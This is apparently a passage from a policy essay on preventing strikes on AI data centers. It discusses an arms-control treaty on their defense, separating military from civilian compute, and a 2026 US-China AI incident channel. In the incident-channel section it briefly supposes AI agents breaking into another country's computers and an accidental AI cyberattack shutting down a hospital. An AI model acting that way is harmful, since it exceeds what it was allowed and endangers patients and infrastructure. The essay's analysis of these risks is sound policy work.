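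China would have little reason to sign an agreement limiting the defense of data centers unless the United States also limited its long-range strike forces, which it needs for many other purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, so that treaty preserved a rough balance. A similar agreement on data centers would favor the United States, because distance would still protect American campuses from most Chinese conventional weapons, while American bombers could reach China's campuses. If the agreement also limited security against hackers, the United States would have the stronger objection.

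Inspectors could detect some breaches. The ABM Treaty relied on satellites for verification and forbade each side to interfere with the other's. In 1983, American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, though the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. Satellites would probably also detect the excavation for a buried gigawatt campus. Mobile air defenses would be harder to police because a battery could arrive within days during a crisis.

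The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed defenses against missiles from other states and terrorists. A treaty limiting data center defenses would face the same problem from the start. Iran has already struck American-owned sites, and no government would leave a campus open to cheap drones to reassure a rival great power. Negotiators could exempt drone defenses and ban only deep burial, but that would leave most forms of protection unrestricted.

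### Separating military and civilian compute

Armies rent commercial computing because they collect more sensor data than their own servers can process, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026). It calls the result a "dual-use trap," in which one data center may serve both a hospital and a targeting system. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that strikes on such sites can spread a conflict beyond its existing borders.

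Governments could reduce the danger by keeping military work in separate buildings. Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to keep civilian objects away from military objectives as far as feasible. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in a war.

A state can move its military computing out of commercial data centers without its rival's agreement. Even the less exposed side benefits, because its commercial sites become harder to justify as targets. The drawbacks fall mainly on its armed forces, which would lose cheap access to a vast pool of machines and rely on fewer sites that an enemy could identify more easily. The state could harden these sites, since military systems need far less space than a commercial cloud.

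The rival would have trouble confirming the separation. Inspectors could check whether a military building had its own power supply and network, but they could not easily prove that no officer was using a commercial service elsewhere. American rules kept most military data off foreign commercial sites, but Iran still accused Amazon of hosting military systems. A government that expected such accusations might let a neutral auditor inspect a few important civilian sites, such as those that serve hospitals.

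Separating military from civilian data centers would do least to prevent a strike on a leading AI project. A model trained in a civilian data center can be copied to a military one within hours, so a rival afraid of the model would care little who owned the building. The data center's legal status would depend on whether the developer intended the model for military use, because "purpose" in the two-part test includes intended future use. That intent would be hard to judge if the company sold the same model to the public and to the armed forces.

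### The US-China incident channel

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue's next session was due by November. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

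According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the channel would let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

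In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks one likely reason to notify is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the US-China channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

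None of this forbids attacking a data center, but the channel could make a preemptive attack less likely. In the earlier example, an exposed state attacked if it saw more than a 25 percent chance that its rival was about to strike. If an unexplained outage raised its estimate to 30 percent, and a convincing explanation lowered it to 20, the state would wait. The governments would have to extend the channel to cover unexplained failures at data centers and on power grids, as well as AI systems that misbehave.

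A government planning an attack could send the same reassuring message, so the message alone might not help much. Technical records that engineers on the other side could check would be more convincing, but they might also reveal how a model works or where a network is weak. Triolo says whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Both countries have reason to join the channel, because neither wants a war over an accident and neither has to give up a weapon. The more exposed side gains more, since a false alarm is more likely to make it attack, but its rival also benefits because it would be the one attacked. This may be why the two governments could agree on a channel without first settling who is ahead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close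 to the most the relationship allows.

Neither side could easily tell if the other had failed to report an incident, unless the effects crossed the border. A government may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Using the channel regularly for minor incidents would give officials on both sides some practice before they had to explain a blackout at a large AI campus during a crisis.
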